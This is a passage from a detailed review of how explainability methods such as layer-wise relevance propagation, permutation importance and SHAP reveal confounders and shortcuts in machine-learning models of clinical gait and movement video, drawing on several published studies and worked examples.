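*On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (2019), by many of the same researchers, applied LRP to force-plate data from 132 patients with various gait disorders of the lower body and 62 healthy controls. The researchers checked the explanations against a clinical expert's judgement and against statistical parametric mapping, which compares the average curves of two groups at every moment of the step and accounts for the similarity between neighbouring moments. They found that relevance tended to fall where the groups differed and on features of walking with a known clinical meaning.

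The same statistical comparison gave a more mixed result in the sex study. LRP marked regions in all three force directions, but only the forward-and-backward regions differed significantly between men and women. The heatmap could still be correct despite this mismatch. The network may combine the forces at two time points, which have the same averages in men and women but rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. A test of each time point separately would miss that. With 62 people, the test could also have missed small differences, or the network could have learned noise.

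The statistical test and the network use the same data, so agreement between them is only partly reassuring. If the patients are older than the controls, the test will find the effects of ageing significant and the heatmap will mark them too. Only the clinician provides an independent check, and even an expert may struggle to separate ageing from the disease when both slow the step or weaken the push-off.

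Some shortcuts are easier to spot on clinical grounds. In the gait study by Sadeghsalehi, the model learned how much attention to give each wearable sensor, and it gave far more to the one on the right foot. Hip osteoarthritis can affect either side, so this made little sense as a sign of the disease. The likely reason is that all 15 patients with osteoarthritis in one hip had it on the right, according to the published description of the dataset. Similarly, 47 stroke patients were affected on the right and 2 on the left, and for stroke the model gave the left foot no attention.

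The published patient description already showed the imbalance, so anyone who checked it before training would have found it, though Sadeghsalehi presents this as a model auditing its own dataset. The link between the imbalance and the sensor preference is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to swap the left and right sensors for half the patients and retrain the model. If the imbalance caused the preference, the preference should then weaken or disappear.

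### Telling four laboratories apart

In *Exploring Dataset Bias and Scaling Techniques in Multi-Source Gait Biomechanics* (2024), Fleischmann, Dietz and colleagues asked whether a network could identify which study a stride came from. They pooled 2,825 strides by 145 healthy adults from four earlier studies, including the 57-person study by Horst and colleagues. All four studies measured walking over level ground.

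As precautions, the researchers used only markers that all four studies had placed at the same points on the body, measured positions from the ankle at the start of the stride, and divided measurements by body height or mass. They also kept all of a person's strides in the same part of the data. Then they scaled the measurements from 0 to 1 in five different ways.

| Scaling | Source identified correctly |
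|---|---|
| Pool the studies, then scale each time point | 99.3% |
| Pool the studies, then scale each measurement as a whole | 98.7% |
| Scale each time point within each study, then pool | 83.6% |
| Scale each measurement within each study, then pool | 82.2% |
| Scale every curve of every stride by its own range | 99.5% |

Always naming the largest study would have been right about 40% of the time. As a check, the researchers gave random labels to strides from a single study, and accuracy fell to about 22%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

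Scaling each curve by its own range removes information about the marker's height and how far it moved, leaving only the shape of its movement over time. Surprisingly, that shape alone was enough to identify the laboratory almost perfectly (last row).

When the researchers pooled the data before scaling, LRP gave some idea of what the network was using. They compared the heatmaps with the study protocols to suggest causes.

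| Source study | What LRP marked | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dorschky (9 people) | Height of the knee markers throughout the stride | Marker placement |
| Dorschky | Height of the outer forefoot markers around heel strike | Participants wore shoes |
| Lencioni (29 people) | Height of the heel markers throughout the stride | Marker placement |
| Lencioni | Vertical force at the very start of the stride | A different rule for where a stride begins |
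| Horst (57 people) | Forward position of the knee as the leg swings | No slow walking in the protocol |

None of these is a difference in health. All nine people in the Dorschky data were men, so the network may also have used sex to recognise that study, despite the division by height.

Fleischmann and colleagues then removed inputs to test whether the heatmaps showed what the network relied on. When they repeated the experiment without the knee markers, the share of Dorschky strides recognised by the network fell from 90.2% to 80.8%. Without the hip markers, which had little relevance in the heatmaps, it rose to 95.1%. These changes are consistent with the heatmaps, but the Dorschky data contain only 265 strides from nine people, so the fall amounts to about 25 strides, fewer than the average participant contributed. Stronger evidence came from hiding the 10% of inputs with the highest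 relevance in each stride, which lowered accuracy under every scaling method, by up to 20 percentage points.

The researchers recommend scaling each study separately before pooling, because doing so made the source hardest to identify. This is sensible for healthy volunteers, although models could still identify the source with more than 80% accuracy. In a diagnostic study where one laboratory measured mostly patients and another mostly controls, stretching both groups to the same range removes part of the real difference between them. The method also requires enough recordings from each laboratory to set the range, which a clinic seeing its first patient does not have.

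### When the laboratory predicts the diagnosis

The volunteers in the four-study experiment had no diagnosis to predict. In an October 2026 preprint, *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues analysed data in which site and disease were closely linked. The data recorded 133 people walking over a pressure-sensitive walkway and came from WearGait-PD, a public dataset collected at three sites.

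| Site | Parkinson's disease | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

A model that used 159 gait features to separate patients from controls had an AUROC of 0.882, with no person in both the training and test data. A model given only the site had an AUROC of 0.955. Within VA-Seattle, the only site with both patients and controls, the gait model's AUROC was 0.668. When the researchers trained it on the other two sites and tested it in Seattle, its AUROC was 0.576. Both Seattle estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that include chance, and a model trained on 35 people would do worse than one trained on 133 even without a shortcut. But the gap between the pooled and within-Seattle results was at least as wide when participants walked quickly, with AUROCs of 0.835 for the pooled data and 0.506 within Seattle.

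Among people with Parkinson's disease, the gait features also distinguished the JHOC site from the Seattle site, with an AUROC of 0.956, against 0.749 for age and sex. The three sites used the same models of equipment and the same protocol, so the difference may come more from the patients than from the equipment. For example, patients at one hospital could be at a later stage of the disease. The Bayview controls were also unexpectedly older than the JHOC patients, averaging 79 years against 66, so a model could have learned to treat an older person's walk as a sign of health.

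To see how much of the score the sites alone could produce, the researchers shuffled the diagnoses within each site and retrained the model. JHOC and Bayview each had only one diagnosis, so only the 35 Seattle labels could change. The AUROC still averaged 0.867, compared with 0.908 for the correct labels under the same simplified procedure. Shuffling across all the sites lowered it to 0.498.

Sifat and colleagues also found that adding gait to site, age and sex did not improve the AUROC. This is weaker evidence against gait than it seems, because AUROC compares every patient with every control, and only 304 of these 4,420 pairs come from the same site. Site alone already puts the other 93% in the right order. If gait ranked the Seattle pairs as well as the within-site result of 0.668 suggests, the overall AUROC would rise by only about 0.01. As the researchers stress, the analysis can't rule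 out that the walkway detects Parkinson's disease, but it does show that the 0.882 can't be used as evidence of this.

Sifat and colleagues advise other teams to first tabulate site against diagnosis, then run a model on the same splits using only site and demographic information, and report results within each site that has both patients and controls. The table has to use the right sites. An early version of their own analysis merged JHOC and Bayview, which would have looked like a single site with 49 patients and 49 controls.

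## Feature importance in two studies of neurological patients

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a neural network, but many models of filmed movement are simpler classifiers that work from a table of named features, such as the average position of a wrist. Permutation importance and SHAP can rank these features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values between patients and measures how many more mistakes the model makes. SHAP splits a single prediction into a contribution from each feature.

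Both methods work poorly when features carry overlapping information, as body measurements largely do. A tall person has long legs, a long trunk and ears near the top of the picture, so a model can infer height from any of them.

### Eight kinds of involuntary movement

In *Deep Learning Pose Estimation for Phenotyping of Co‐Occurring Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders*, Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026) filmed 21 patients and four healthy controls at a clinic in Montpellier. Hyperkinetic disorders cause involuntary movements, and many patients have several kinds at once. The model had to judge whether each of the 25 people had each of eight kinds, a total of 200 yes-or-no decisions. Two clinicians labelled the videos separately, then agreed on the final labels.

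Staff used smartphones to film the participants as they rested, held postures and did tasks such as finger tapping and writing. Pose estimation found 17 keypoints in each frame. The researchers cut the videos into ten-second windows and calculated 22 features for each keypoint, or 374 per window. For each kind of movement, a classifier gave every window a probability. The person's score was the 90th percentile of those probabilities, so a movement could raise the score even if it appeared in only a small part of the recording.

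The paper's best result is 172 correct decisions out of 200, or 86%. The researchers got this result by choosing the best model for each kind of movement after seeing the test results, and they describe it as an upper bound. When they chose models using only data from the training participants, 153 decisions were correct, or 76.5%. The table compares the 172 correct decisions with the result of a rule that ignores the video and always gives the more common answer.

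| Movement | People who have it | Correct with the more common answer | Correct with the best model, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dystonia (sustained, twisted postures) | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| Tremor | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Myoclonus (sudden jerks) | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Athetosis (slow writhing) | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Stereotypies (repeated, patterned movements) | 7 | 18 | 21 |
| Chorea (irregular, purposeless movements) | 6 | 19 | 22 |
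| Ballismus (large flinging movements) | 3 | 22 | 23 |
| Tics | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | | 148 | 172 |

The rule gets 148 decisions right, only five fewer than the 153 in the main analysis. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because the researchers set its thresholds to balance missed cases against false alarms, not to maximise correct decisions. Its average AUROC was 0.767, so it ranked people better than chance. But a ranking of features can only explain what a model does, and this model added little to the base rates.

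### Permutation importance on held-out patients

Permutation importance compares the model's error before and after shuffling. Cif and colleagues counted errors per person:

importance of feature j = error with j shuffled − error with nothing shuffled

error = (FP + FN) / N

FP is the number of people the model wrongly classifies as having the movement, FN is the number it wrongly classifies as not having it, and N is the number of people tested. The procedure has four steps.

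1. Divide the 25 participants into three groups. Train the model on two groups, and use only those groups to choose the features and set the thresholds.
2. Run the model on the third group. Combine each person's windows into one score, compare it with the threshold, and count the errors.
3. Shuffle one feature among the windows of the third group and leave every other feature alone. Run the same model again with the same thresholds, and count the errors again.
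4. Repeat this for every feature, let each group take a turn as the test group, and keep the features whose effect is stable across groups.

The researchers do not retrain the model after shuffling, so the result describes the finished model. They test it on held-out people because a model that has memorised its training data can depend on features that are useless for anyone else.

Each test group contained about eight people. If the model makes two mistakes in a group of eight before shuffling and three afterwards, the importance is 3/8 − 2/8 = 0.125, which is the smallest possible increase because it comes from one person's result. The published chart also converts the importances for each kind of movement into shares of a total, so a reader cannot tell whether shuffling changed the decision for one person or for ten.

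### Why displacement identified tremor

The model relied mainly on the sustained displacement of the keypoints and the overall amount of movement, and much less on rhythm. Tremor is rhythmic, so a clinician might expect a peak in a narrow frequency band to be more important. The model's reliance on displacement and amount of movement could reflect a real sign of tremor, an effect of posture or body size, or chance in a small sample.

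Cif and colleagues favour the first explanation. They point out that tremor frequency varies between people and tasks, and that ten seconds may be too short to estimate it reliably. The features also capture rhythm poorly. Only two of the 22 features per keypoint describe it, namely the strongest frequency and the size of its peak. When someone taps a finger twice a second, the strongest frequency may well be 2 Hz even if there is also a tremor at 5 Hz. No keypoint lies beyond the wrist, so the features miss fine tremor of the fingers. The patient list mentions tremor for only five people, although 15 have the label, so in many of them the tremor was probably slight or occasional. The low rank of rhythm is therefore weak evidence about whether the patients' tremor was rhythmic.

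A family's share of the total importance also depends on how many features it contains. If every feature were equally important, the two rhythm features would account for only 9% of the total, and larger families would appear to dominate.

As the first row of the table shows, all 21 patients had dystonia and none of the controls did, so everyone with tremor also had dystonia. A model that recognised dystonia perfectly and labelled it tremor would be right about the 15 patients with tremor and the four controls, and wrong about the other six patients. That is 19 correct out of 25, two more than the best tremor model achieved. The researchers found that the dystonia and tremor models relied on similar posture features, and they note that tremor often occurs on top of an abnormal posture. However, the tremor model could be relying mostly on the abnormal posture itself. That would be a shortcut,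 because it would fail on the many people who have tremor without dystonia.

Body size could enter through the definition of displacement. For a keypoint x pixels across and y pixels down, the paper defines it as

d = √(x² + y²),

which is the distance from the origin of the image, normally the top left corner. A person who sits perfectly still has a large displacement by this definition. Suppose someone's ear is 960 pixels across and 300 down, so that d is about 1,006. If a shorter person sits in the same chair with an ear at 350 down, d is about 1,022. If the taller person's head now shakes by five pixels to either side, d varies between about 1,001 and 1,011, but its average stays at 1,006. The average therefore separates two people of different heights and does not separate a still head from a shaking one.

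Other features calculated from d, such as its standard deviation and range, do respond to shaking, so part of the "overall movement" that identified tremor may be real. The team also tried to keep the camera at a consistent distance, which limits the effect of framing but not of height. For one of the paper's illustrations, the team subtracted each keypoint's median position before plotting the signal. Doing the same before calculating the features would remove most of the problem, but the paper's formula for the features doesn't include that step.

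The small sample could also have produced the ranking by chance. The best tremor model classified 17 people correctly, compared with 15 for always answering "tremor". With 374 features and about eight people per test group, shuffling some features will change a decision or two by luck. Poor labels are a less likely cause, since the two clinicians agreed well on tremor before they discussed it (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.724).

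The most useful test would compare windows with and without tremor from the same patient doing the same task. The patient's height, the chair and the camera are the same in both, and any lasting dystonia should be similar. If the model's scores are higher in the windows with tremor, it is detecting something that comes and goes with the tremor. If the scores are equal, it is relying on the patient's identity, the posture or the image. The clinicians have already labelled the windows, so this test needs no new recordings.

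The researchers could separate posture from body size by retraining the model on joint angles, or on positions scaled by body size. Either change would remove most of the effect of height, but a twisted neck would still show up in the data. They could measure the role of luck by shuffling the tremor labels between patients, repeating the whole analysis many times, and counting how often displacement still ranks first. Until someone does this, the accompanying dystonia explains the ranking at least as well as the tremor does.

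### The ataxia study and Shapley values

A larger study, also published in 2026, used SHAP to measure feature importance. In *Leveraging machine learning for digital gait analysis in ataxia*, Wegner, Grobe-Einsler and colleagues analysed 159 videos of 91 patients with ataxia and 28 healthy controls. The model had to reproduce the gait score from a standard clinical scale, the Scale for the Assessment and Rating of Ataxia (SARA). To give this score, a neurologist watches the person walk and turn beside a wall, then walk heel to toe, and rates them from 0 (normal) to 8 (unable to walk). The model received data only from the ordinary walking, and the study excluded anyone who scored above 4.

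A tablet computer in front of the participant recorded the walk, and pose estimation found 17 keypoints per frame. From these the researchers derived 16 signals that change over time:

- the horizontal positions of both hips, wrists and ankles (six signals);
- six distances, such as the gap between the ankles and the distance from neck to hip;
- the angle at each shoulder between the wrist and the hip, which shows how far the arm is from the trunk (two signals);
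- the angle at each hip between the two ankles, which shows how far apart the feet are (two signals).

The software package tsfresh then calculated 794 features, such as variance and number of peaks, from each of the 16 signals, for a total of 12,704. An XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, predicted the score from these features. The researchers tested it on one video at a time and kept that person's other videos out of the training data. The best version used the distances and angles but not the horizontal positions. Among patients, its typical error was 0.69 points, and it accounted for 59% of the variation in the scores.

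SHAP explains a prediction by adding the features one at a time. It starts from the model's average output, with no information about the patient. It then fills in the patient's real values one by one and notes how much each one changes the output. The change can depend on which features are already in place, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. In symbols, the share of feature i is

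φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The features' shares add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

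To rank features across a whole study, researchers usually average the sizes of the shares over all patients, ignoring their signs. Wegner and colleagues calculated SHAP values on the held-out videos and ranked the 16 signals. The four angles, two at the shoulders and two at the hips, ranked highest, though the paper gives their order inconsistently. The highest-ranked distance was from the right hip to the right wrist, and the highest-ranked position was the right hip's. The shoulder angles mattered most for telling neighbouring scores apart.

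### Do the signals match the clinical scale?

The hip and shoulder angles match what neurologists know about ataxia better than they match the scale. People with ataxia walk with their feet wide apart, stagger, and use their arms to balance an unsteady trunk. The hip angles measure the wide stance quite directly, and the shoulder angles should show the arms moving away from the body. However, the scale's criteria cover staggering and missteps, not arm movements. The neurologists did not record their reasons for each score, so nobody can check whether the patients' arm movements influenced them. Wegner and colleagues suggest recording such reasons in future, for example by counting how often the left arm strikes out.

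Balancing with the arms is a form of compensation, as trunk movement may be in a hand test, and a real consequence of the disease, even though the scale doesn't mention it. A comparison on 41 videos gives some evidence that arm movement is a useful signal. A model that used only the shoulder angles reproduced the neurologists' scores slightly better than three experts who watched the videos, with an F1 score of 64% against 61%. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.) But the researchers tried every combination of the four types of signal and reported the best, which favours the model, and a gap of three points on 41 videos could easily be chance.

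The angles may also rank highly because they are cleaner measurements, even if step width in centimetres would be just as informative about ataxia. The participant walks along the camera's line of sight, which changes every distance in pixels but hardly affects the angles.

Using angles does not remove the effect of body proportions either. Suppose two people each have hips 20 cm apart and stand with their feet directly below them. The angle at the hip is 14.0 degrees for the person with 80 cm legs and 12.5 degrees for the person with 90 cm legs. The person with shorter legs seems to have a slightly wider stance, although both are standing in the same way.

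A signal's name also doesn't show which of its 794 tsfresh features the model used. Some of these features count events, such as peaks, and longer videos contain more of them. The researchers cut the videos to a common length for a different type of model but not for this one. If unsteady patients take longer to walk the distance, the number of peaks in the shoulder angle partly measures the length of the video. Slow walking is a real effect of ataxia, but the ranking seems to show arm movement, and the length also depends on when someone started and stopped recording. Cutting all the videos to the same length and repeating the SHAP analysis would show how much this matters.

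### Two identical features

A small example shows how overlapping features affect both methods. Suppose features a and b are identical, with a value of 2 for half the people and −2 for the other half, and the correct answer for each person is that value. One model computes f = a, and another computes f = 0.5a + 0.5b. Since a and b are always equal, both models make the same correct prediction for everyone.

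For one person, a and b are both 2. The most common version of SHAP treats features as independent, so when a is missing, it fills in values of a from the whole dataset, even when b is known. For f = a, adding a raises the output from 0 to 2 and adding b does not change it, in either order, so the SHAP values for a and b are (2, 0). For f = 0.5a + 0.5b, adding each feature raises the output by 1, so the SHAP values are (1, 1).

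Permutation importance also differs between the models. Shuffling the values of a gives half the people the wrong value. In the first model, their predictions are then wrong by 4, so the squared error is 16 for them and 8 on average over everyone. In the second model, b is still correct, which halves their error to 2, so the squared error is 4 for them and 2 on average over everyone.

| | f = a | f = 0.5a + 0.5b |
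|---|---|---|
| SHAP values of a and b | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Squared error after shuffling a | 8 | 2 |
| Squared error after shuffling b | 0 | 2 |
| Squared error after shuffling both together | 8 | 8 |

Both methods correctly describe each model's formula. They mislead only a reader who wants to know what information the model needs, because that is the same for both models. Another version of SHAP accounts for the overlap by filling in 2 for a when given only that b is 2. This gives (1, 1) for both models, but it credits b in a model that never uses b. Only the last row of the table is the same for both models and gives no credit to an unused feature.

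A small change in the training data or settings can decide which of two similar features a model relies on. The ataxia study may be an example. The preprint *Sensor-free motion registration and automated movement evaluation* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same number of videos, first discarded the features with low SHAP values. The distance from the neck to the left hip was then the most important signal for separating scores 1 and 2. The published analysis does not include that step, and shoulder angles were generally the most important signals in its comparisons of neighbouring scores. Overlapping signals could explain the change, but the researchers also altered other parts of the analysis.

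The distance from neck to hip is the length of the trunk in pixels, so it depends on height and distance from the camera as well as on posture. A clinician looking for shortcuts would therefore have had good reason to ask about height after seeing the preprint's ranking, but much less reason after seeing only the published one.

### How shuffling one feature can hide height

Permutation importance can completely miss a confounder that two features both reflect. In a hypothetical study of 100 patients and 100 controls, 90 of the patients are short and 90 of the controls are tall. A model scores each person on leg length, trunk length and arm swing. Leg and trunk length each count +1 for a short person and −1 for a tall one. Arm swing counts +1 if it is reduced and −1 if it is normal. It is reduced in 90% of patients and normal in 90% of controls, regardless of height. The model adds the three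 numbers and classifies the person as a patient if the total is above zero.

Leg length and trunk length always give the same prediction, so together they override arm swing. The model therefore predicts according to height for every person, and it is wrong for 20 of the 200. The table gives the average result of many random shuffles.

| Shuffled feature | Errors out of 200 | Importance |
|---|---|---|
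| None | 20 | |
| Leg length | 20 | 0 |
| Trunk length | 20 | 0 |
| Arm swing | 20 | 0 |
| Leg and trunk length together | 100 | 0.40 |

Shuffling leg length gives half the people the wrong value. For them, leg and trunk length now cancel out, so the prediction depends on arm swing, which is wrong 10% of the time, just as height was. The number of errors doesn't change, so leg length appears useless. The same happens with trunk length. Shuffling arm swing has no effect because the other two features still outweigh it. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that the model uses none of them.

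Grouped permutation shuffles leg and trunk length together, so each person receives both values from the same other person. The model still relies on height, but the height now belongs to someone else, so the model is wrong half the time. The pair has an importance of 0.40, although their individual importances add up to zero. Adding up individual importances therefore cannot replace shuffling the features as a group.

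SHAP would detect height in this example but understate its importance. For a short patient with reduced arm swing, each of the three features contributes +1 to the score, so in a ranking, arm swing would tie for first place with two body measurements. Readers would see that height accounts for two-thirds of the score only if they realised that both measurements measure height and added their contributions together.

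Cif and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time and then combined the results by type of feature and part of the body. Many of their features are close copies of each other. For each keypoint, the mean, the median and three rolling averages of displacement are nearly the same number, and the nose, eyes and ears move together. Shuffling one of these features leaves nearly the same information in the others. It can also create impossible data, such as a window in which the average displacement is greater than the maximum, and a model's response to such data is a poor guide to how it behaves on real patients. Shuffling all the position features together between patients would avoid most of these problems and show how far the model's decisions depend on where the person appears in the picture.

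Researchers must decide which features to group. For height, they can measure each participant's height and group the features that correlate with it among the controls. The group will probably include some signs of disease, such as stride length, which depends on both height and illness. High importance for the group is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses height. Low importance is more reassuring, provided that no feature outside the group also carries information about height.

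### Confounders that are not in the table

A feature-importance ranking can include only the features that the researchers calculated. Neither study gave its model the participants' age or height, so neither attribute could appear in the rankings, even if it strongly affected the movements that were ranked.

Wegner and colleagues checked separately whether the model was using age as a shortcut. They concluded that it was not, because age accounted for less of the variation in gait scores than the model did. This conclusion goes too far, because if age accounts for a tenth of the variation and the model for 59%, part of that 59% could still come from age. As with height, a better check is to compare the model's scores among people who are equally ill, as measured by their SARA scores. The paper does not discuss height as a possible shortcut.

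They also compared the size of the model's errors between groups and judged the differences unimportant. The typical error was 0.63 points for men and 0.75 for women. These figures don't include the direction of the errors, so they cannot show whether the model systematically scores women or short people too high.

One result in the ataxia study deserves particular caution. The model separated healthy controls from patients whose walking the neurologist had scored as normal (0) with an F1 score of 76%, but its F1 score for separating patients with scores of 0 and 1 was only 62%. The researchers think that patients with normal scores already have changes too subtle for a neurologist to see. This is plausible, because studies with body-worn sensors have found such changes before symptoms appear. But the model could also have used any other difference between patients and controls, and the clinical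 score can't help determine which it used in this comparison.

Suppose the patients had come straight from the waiting room in thick jackets, while the volunteers wore none. There is no sign that this happened. A thick jacket holds the arms away from the body, so it would change the shoulder angles. SHAP would rank those angles first, and grouped permutation would show that the model depends on them. A neurologist would think of patients balancing with their arms and would probably accept the ranking. No method of ranking the features could correct this mistake, because none of the features records whether someone wore a jacket.

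To find a confounder like this, someone has to think to check for it. Rewatching the videos would reveal the jackets. Height is harder to judge from video, and neither paper lists it in its table of participants.

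## Hand tests in which the model relies on the trunk or legs

Suppose a hospital films stroke patients and healthy volunteers as they touch a finger to their nose, and a model learns to distinguish the two groups using whole-body keypoints. Permutation importance or SHAP then ranks trunk movement above hand movement. A neurologist who scores this test by watching the hand might well suspect a shortcut. Models of real hand and arm tests have also relied on the shoulder and chest.

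A model may rely on the trunk or legs in a hand test for several reasons. The patients may really move their trunks more than the volunteers do, or they may be shorter. Staff may have seated or filmed the two groups differently. The pose estimation software may also track the trunk well and the hand badly. The reason matters because a real sign of disease should stay in the model, whereas a difference in seating requires new recordings and poor tracking requires a better camera.

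### A finger-to-nose model that relied on the shoulder

The closest real case is the Parkinson's model in *Detecting the symptoms of Parkinson’s disease with non-standard video*. Seven of its 13 features came from the shoulder, which surprised the researchers. These features probably also describe the trunk, because the shoulder positions are relative to the hip and so change when a seated person leans, twists the trunk or raises the shoulder. None of the seven was a joint angle, which would have described the arm relative to the trunk. A second type of model, trained on a different grouping of the same people, also relied mainly on the shoulder and elbow.

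Four of the shoulder features measure how strongly a signal repeats at a set number of cycles per clip. In a clip of 19 seconds, the median length, the slower features cover 0.15 to 0.52 cycles per second, which matches the test's pace of one repetition every two to seven seconds. The fastest covers about 4 cycles per second, close to the rate of a typical Parkinson's tremor. These features could therefore reflect real signs of Parkinson's, but they also depend on how long the test took. For example, a feature for 76 cycles describes 4.0 cycles per second in a 19-second clip but 6.3 in a 12-second clip.

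Another feature measures pauses, defined as time when the shoulder moves at less than 60% of its maximum speed in that clip. A single tracking error can distort it. If the shoulder never moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, but the software misplaces it in one frame and records a speed of 1.0, all the real movement falls below the 60% threshold and counts as a pause. The researchers smoothed some versions of each signal, which would reduce such errors.

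There is modest evidence against a difference in seating or camera position. The same people also turned an outstretched hand over and back, and models trained on those videos performed at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.44. If seating or camera position had differed between sessions with and without symptoms, those models could probably have used the difference too. But each model had its own split of the few participants, so the comparison is loose.

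The repeated sessions are a better test of whether the model relies on height. If its score changes with one person's symptoms as the medication takes effect, height can't explain the change.

### Signs of disease in the trunk

During a hand test, someone who cannot fully straighten an elbow may compensate by leaning towards the target. Dystonia can twist the trunk directly, and ataxia can make it unsteady. *Deep Learning Pose Estimation for Multi-Label Recognition of Combined Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders* (2026) suggests that adjustments near the centre of the body can be the main thing visible in a video of a patient with tremor.

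Involuntary movement may also be easier to detect in a part of the body that should be still. *Vision-based assessment of parkinsonism and levodopa-induced dyskinesia with pose estimation* trained models to rate dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that Parkinson's medication can cause. When people drank from a cup, the models rated the arms noticeably less accurately than other parts of the body. The researchers think the models could not tell voluntary arm movements from involuntary ones, and the arms were more often hidden from the camera. A model that relied on the trunk would avoid some of this confusion, but it might still do poorly, since the correlation between predicted and actual severity in the drinking task was only 0.043.

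Researchers can check whether the trunk movement is real by asking clinicians to score it separately from the hand, without telling them the diagnosis or the model's output. If the trunk feature rises with the clinicians' scores, it measures a movement that people can see. If patients with weaker arms also have higher trunk scores, compensation for the weakness is a likely explanation.

In *Trustworthy AI Assessment of Quality of movements in Trunk Control Rehabilitation Exercises*, Sherman (2022) studied fifteen typically developing children, aged 4 to 10, who sat on a stool and reached for targets on a table. A model predicted a physiotherapist's scores for the quality of their movements with an F1 score of 65%. Sherman separately tested how well models detected compensatory movements. The thesis lists examples such as leaning the trunk, lifting the bottom off the seat, swinging the feet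 and extending the feet for balance. Reliance on the legs could therefore be justified in a model of a reaching test.

### Seating, height and the camera

The children in Sherman's study had no movement disorder, so leaning or moving the feet was not a sign of disease in them. Anyone leans when a target is beyond arm's reach. If the target is 60 cm in front of the shoulder, a person with a 65 cm arm can touch it without leaning, but a person with a 55 cm arm has to bring the shoulder forward by 5 cm. If the patients are shorter than the controls, or if staff place their chairs further back, trunk movement will separate the groups even when everyone's arms are healthy.

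Dividing the coordinates by body height does not remove this effect, because the shorter person really does lean. The camera angle also matters, because a forward lean is obvious from the side but moves the shoulder very little in a front view. A clinic that films its wheelchair users from the side would therefore record more trunk movement in them.

The direct test is to record people again in the same type of chair, with their feet supported, the camera fixed and the target at the same fraction of each person's arm length. If trunk movement no longer predicts the diagnosis, the original seating or reach was probably responsible. Strapping the trunk to the chair would not show whether the setup was responsible, because it would also prevent compensatory trunk movement. An easier check, using existing videos, is whether controls with shorter arms lean more.

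### Blurred hands and averaged-out jerks

A camera that records 30 frames a second may gather light for up to a thirtieth of a second per frame. In that time a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 3.3 cm, while a trunk moving at 5 cm per second travels less than 0.2 cm. The hand blurs while the trunk stays sharp, so the software is more likely to get the hand's position wrong.

Blur does not always ruin the measurement. *Video-based quantification of human movement frequency using pose estimation* tested healthy adults who tapped their fingers, opened and closed their hands, or turned them over at target rates of one to four times a second. The frequencies from pose estimation agreed closely with those from manual inspection. But a program can count movements correctly and still misjudge their size or smoothness, which a clinical model may need.

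Researchers can compare tracking error across joints by manually marking the true positions in a few hundred frames. The Parkinson's researchers had no such measurements for their own videos. They cite an earlier evaluation in which their software misplaced hand joints by about 11 mm on average, but blur in their own footage may have increased the error. Tracking error should also be measured separately for patients and controls, because a model could use a difference between the groups as a shortcut.

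If tracking errors are much larger for the hand than for the trunk, researchers can add random errors as large as the hand's to the trunk keypoints and retrain the model. If the hand then becomes more important to the model, this suggests that tracking quality influenced the original ranking.

Fast movement can also be lost after tracking, when researchers summarise the data. The models in *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (2026) consistently failed to recognise myoclonus, sudden jerks that an experienced clinician recognises immediately. The researchers attribute this to their ten-second summaries, which average the jerks away, as well as to a shortage of examples and a lack of tasks designed to bring the jerks out. For example, a jerk that moves the hand 10 cm for a tenth of a second raises the hand's average displacement over ten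 seconds by only 0.1 cm, whereas a constant lean of 1 cm raises the trunk's average by 1 cm. Features that detect single events might help with this problem, but accurate tracking would not.

Poor measurement of the hand explains only why the hand ranks low. The trunk can rank high only if it carries some information about the diagnosis, whether from the disease, the seating or a difference in tracking between the groups. Evidence that the hand was blurred therefore doesn't show that the trunk is a safe feature to use.

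| Test | If the trunk shows a real sign | If seating or reach differs | If the hand is poorly tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians score the trunk separately | Score rises with arm impairment | Score follows arm length or chair position | Not informative |
| Same seating and relative reach for everyone | Trunk still predicts the diagnosis | Trunk loses its predictive value | Hand still ranks low |
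| Sharper video of the hand | Trunk still predicts the diagnosis | Trunk still predicts the diagnosis | Hand becomes more important |

### Hiding the hand or the trunk

Ablation measures how much each part of the body can contribute. Researchers retrain the model once without the trunk keypoints and once without the hand keypoints, then compare both versions with the full model on new people. If the version without the trunk does as well as the full model, the developers can use it and don't need to know why the trunk ranked high. If it does much worse, the trunk provides information that the tracked hand does not. A real sign, a difference in seating or a blurred hand could each explain this result equally well, so the tests in the table are still necessary.

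Tracking the hand alone can be enough to predict a clinician's rating of a hand test. *A Video-Based Method for Objectively Rating Ataxia* (2016) describes a model that tracked the patient's hand during the finger-to-nose test and predicted the rating on a scale from 0 to 4. For patients left out of the training data, its average error was 0.363 points, and its predictions correlated with the clinician's ratings at 0.835. The researchers describe this accuracy as comparable to the agreement between clinicians on a similar scale.

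A model can still detect trunk movement from the hand after researchers remove the trunk keypoints. If someone leans 10 cm to the side without moving the arm relative to the trunk, the hand also moves 10 cm. Subtracting the shoulder's position from the hand's removes that movement, but twisting the trunk can still swing the hand around the shoulder. If researchers hide the hand instead, the model can still infer much of the hand's movement from the elbow and forearm.

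### Chest sensors in children with a nerve injury

Leypold, Bahm and colleagues (2024) avoided several of these problems in *The use of accelerometers to assess upper limb function* by using sensors instead of video. They studied 20 patients with obstetric brachial plexus palsy, an injury at birth to the nerves that supply the arm, and 10 healthy children. The patients averaged about 12 years old. Each participant wore accelerometers on both wrists, both upper arms and the breastbone.

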